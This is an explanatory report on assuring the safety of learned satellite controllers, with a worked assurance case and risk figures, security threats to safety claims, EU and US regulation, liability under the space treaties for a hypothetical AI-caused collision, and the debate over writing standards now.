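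Suppose a satellite has solar panels on one side, a learned attitude controller and a conventional backup. The team claims that the learned controller will cause the loss of the satellite in fewer than one in 100,000 turns.

The claim applies only if all three wheels work, the battery is at least 60% full, and the satellite is rotating at less than 5 degrees per second when the turn begins. The two main hazards are that the panels face away from the Sun until the battery runs flat, and that the satellite spins too fast to communicate.

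| Step | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Limits on rotation and on time away from the Sun prevent both hazards | Failure analysis and battery calculations | A hazard nobody listed |
| Training | The simulator covers the conditions the satellite will meet | Measurements of the real wheels and sensors | Effects nobody measured, such as InnoCube's slow wheels |
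| Controller | It breaks a limit in fewer than 1 turn in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated turns without a failure | Whether the result holds in orbit |
| Backup | It rescues the satellite at least 99 times in 100 | 300 deliberate failures on test hardware, all recovered | Whether engineers chose the right failures |
| Deployment | The satellite runs the tested software in the tested conditions | File checks and a trial in shadow mode | Undetected tampering or sensor faults |

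If the controller fails in one turn in 1,000 and the backup misses one failure in 100, the satellite is lost in one turn in 100,000, provided the two fail independently. If one turn in 10,000 also involves a gyroscope fault that defeats both, the total risk rises to about 11 in 100,000, or 11 times the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000. A second independent sensor would strengthen the assurance case more than another million simulated turns.

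Writing the case this way lets a reviewer see that the whole claim depends on two controllers being independent, and ask for evidence that they are. It doesn't remove the doubts, and a long document can make weak evidence look strong.

### How a security breach undoes a safety claim

All the test results in this example are for one network with one set of limits. If an intruder replaces the network or raises the backup's rotation limit from 5 to 50 degrees per second, the results no longer apply to the satellite, even though they still hold for the software on the ground.

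The calculation also fails under attack, because someone with access to both the controller and the backup can deliberately make them fail together. The probability that both fail is then close to 100%. A safety case for OPS-SAT that relied on separating experiments from the flight software would have been wrong once the Thales team crossed from one to the other.

A safety case therefore also needs security claims, for example that nobody can change the limits without a separate key. It should also list the events that suspend it. After an unexplained change to a file, for example, the satellite could return to its conventional controller until engineers have established what happened, provided the team has grounds to trust that controller's software.

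Safety and security can conflict because security engineers want to repair a flaw quickly, while safety engineers want to repeat their tests after every change. A team can reduce this conflict by keeping the network, guardrail and communications software separate, so that a repair to one doesn't require new evidence for all three.

### What regulators require

Europe has no shared law on satellite safety yet. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act, which would set rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability. The main technical requirements are in Title IV, according to the European Parliament's *EU space law*. The Parliament's industry committee approved its version of the act on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to the law firm WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). The Parliament and the Council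 of the EU, which represents the member states, still had to agree on a final text.

The member states' disagreements are mostly about who the law covers and who enforces it, and settling them would not establish how to test a neural network. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026), a US government summary, lists how to treat satellites with both civil and military uses among the open issues. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, argued that these satellites pose the same risk of collision as others and should meet the same technical rules (Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on Space Act*).

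A proposed change to the EU Space Act could still affect AI. The Commission wanted separate cybersecurity rules for space, but the Council's March 2026 text would bring space under the EU's existing cybersecurity law, NIS2, as E+H's *EU Space Act vs NIS2* explains. The Parliament's committee also favours the Council's approach.

The Council would also exclude collision-avoidance service providers from the Act entirely, according to Gleiss Lutz, another law firm. A company selling AI-generated avoidance advice might then have no duties under the Act, although the satellite's operator could still have some.

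The committee would treat certain applications as approved if a regulator missed its deadline. With some exceptions, this could let an operator launch an unfamiliar control system before the regulator had finished examining it. But it would also keep a slow regulator from blocking a sound satellite indefinitely.

The EU AI Act is already law, but it covers satellites only in part. It excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed solely for scientific research. Its "high-risk" rules apply to safety components of listed products, such as lifts and medical devices, and of critical digital infrastructure. Satellites are not a listed product, but a controller that keeps a public communications network running might count as part of digital infrastructure. A controller on an imaging satellite probably would not.

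In the United States, the FCC licenses a satellite's use of radio and reviews its plan to limit debris, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private Earth-imaging satellites. These licences do not certify the control software. Under debris rules that the FCC adopted in 2020, applicants could generally treat the risk of hitting a large object as near zero while their satellite was able to manoeuvre out of the way. That assumption does not account for how well the avoidance software works, which is in doubt when a neural network chooses the burn.

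American cybersecurity policy also relies heavily on voluntary action. Space Policy Directive-5, issued in 2020, calls for operators to protect their satellites' command links from unauthorised access, but doesn't itself bind private companies.

On the day of the committee's vote, an American delegation met European diplomats in Brussels to object to rules in the European plan that would apply to foreign satellites, according to UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law* (2026), which retells another outlet's report. If the two sides don't agree, an operator could need different evidence for each market.

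### A collision between two states' satellites

International law covers liability for damage after a collision. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. For damage in orbit, Article III makes the state liable only if the damage is "due to its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible", but the Convention doesn't define fault.

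Suppose a company in State A lets a learned planner choose avoidance burns. The company's satellite is due to miss one from State B by about 2.2 kilometres, but a receiver fault makes the software calculate a collision. Ten hours before the encounter, the planner commands a burn of 2 centimetres per second. This shifts the satellite by 3 × 0.02 m/s × 36,000 s, or about 2,200 metres, and puts it on a collision course with State B's satellite. The guardrail uses the same false position and allows the burn. The collision destroys State B's satellite, worth $80 million.

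State B can probably show what caused the damage, since tracking data would reveal the burn. Fault is harder to prove because software is not a person, so State B has to find a human decision to blame. It could point out that the company had no independent check on the satellite's position, although ECSS requires two independent measurements for mission-critical functions. The company may also have had several ground passes in which to notice the burn and reverse it. State A's regulator may have licensed the satellite without asking about either.

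State A might reply that a human operator with the same false position would have ordered the same burn. That is a good defense of using AI, but not of failing to check the position. If the company had followed every accepted practice and the receiver had failed in an entirely new way, State B might recover nothing.

In *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, Tricco, Almenar and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the software developer's state could be the one at fault, or whether an AI system should have its own legal personality. Under the Convention, a state becomes a launching state by launching the satellite, arranging the launch, or providing the territory or facility for it. Writing the software does not make a state a launching state, so State B would have no claim under the Convention against a developer's state that did none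 of these things. It is less clear whether a foreign developer is a person for whom State A "is responsible". Legal personality for the AI would not help State B much, because a program has no money to pay compensation.

Suppose that debris destroys a $40 million satellite from State C, and that State B's operator had ignored a late warning. Under Article IV, State C can claim the full amount from either State A or State B. If State A was three-quarters at fault and State B paid, State B could recover $30 million from State A. If nobody can establish the shares of fault, State A and State B split the cost equally.

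State A would hold most of the evidence. State B would want the network's inputs, the weights and the guardrail's log, but the Convention has no procedure for making State A release them. If diplomacy doesn't settle the claim within a year, either state can request a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound. Neither government brought a formal claim after an American and a Russian satellite collided in 2009, so the most obvious test of Article III produced no ruling.

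Operators therefore have an incentive not to keep detailed records, which help engineers prevent accidents but may also prove that the operator was at fault in one. A licence that required such records would remove that incentive.

### Whether to write standards now

Supporters of early standards argue that a lack of standards holds back safe systems. When each project has to define its own rules, the second team to fly a learned controller can't easily rely on the first team's acceptance, and customers can't compare the two projects. A standard could also narrow the trust gap by specifying how much evidence an operator needs to justify a trial. After a collision, both states would have a benchmark for judging fault.

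Others would wait for more flight experience before setting standards. According to the handbook, the UK Space Agency regarded global technical standards as necessary for innovation, trade and safety, while France's CNES preferred to learn from individual projects and standardise once it had enough material.

The InnoCube case supports the French caution about early standards. If a standard had accepted simulated settling times as proof, LeLaR would have qualified with times about half as long as the real ones. A certificate based on a poor method can be worse than none, because operators may stop looking for the error and later cite the certificate in their defence. Established standards can also take years to change, and ECSS asks readers to treat its advice on the seven challenges as adaptable while research continues.

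Engineers could apply some rules now, without waiting for a complete answer. Guardrails, backup controllers and the programs that hold an agent's permissions are conventional software, so customers can already require them to meet category A or B. A first standard for the network itself could let teams choose how to verify it, but require them to publish the tested conditions and a predicted range of performance before flight, and the results afterwards. After a few dozen flights, engineers could see which ground tests had predicted the results and base stricter rules on those tests.
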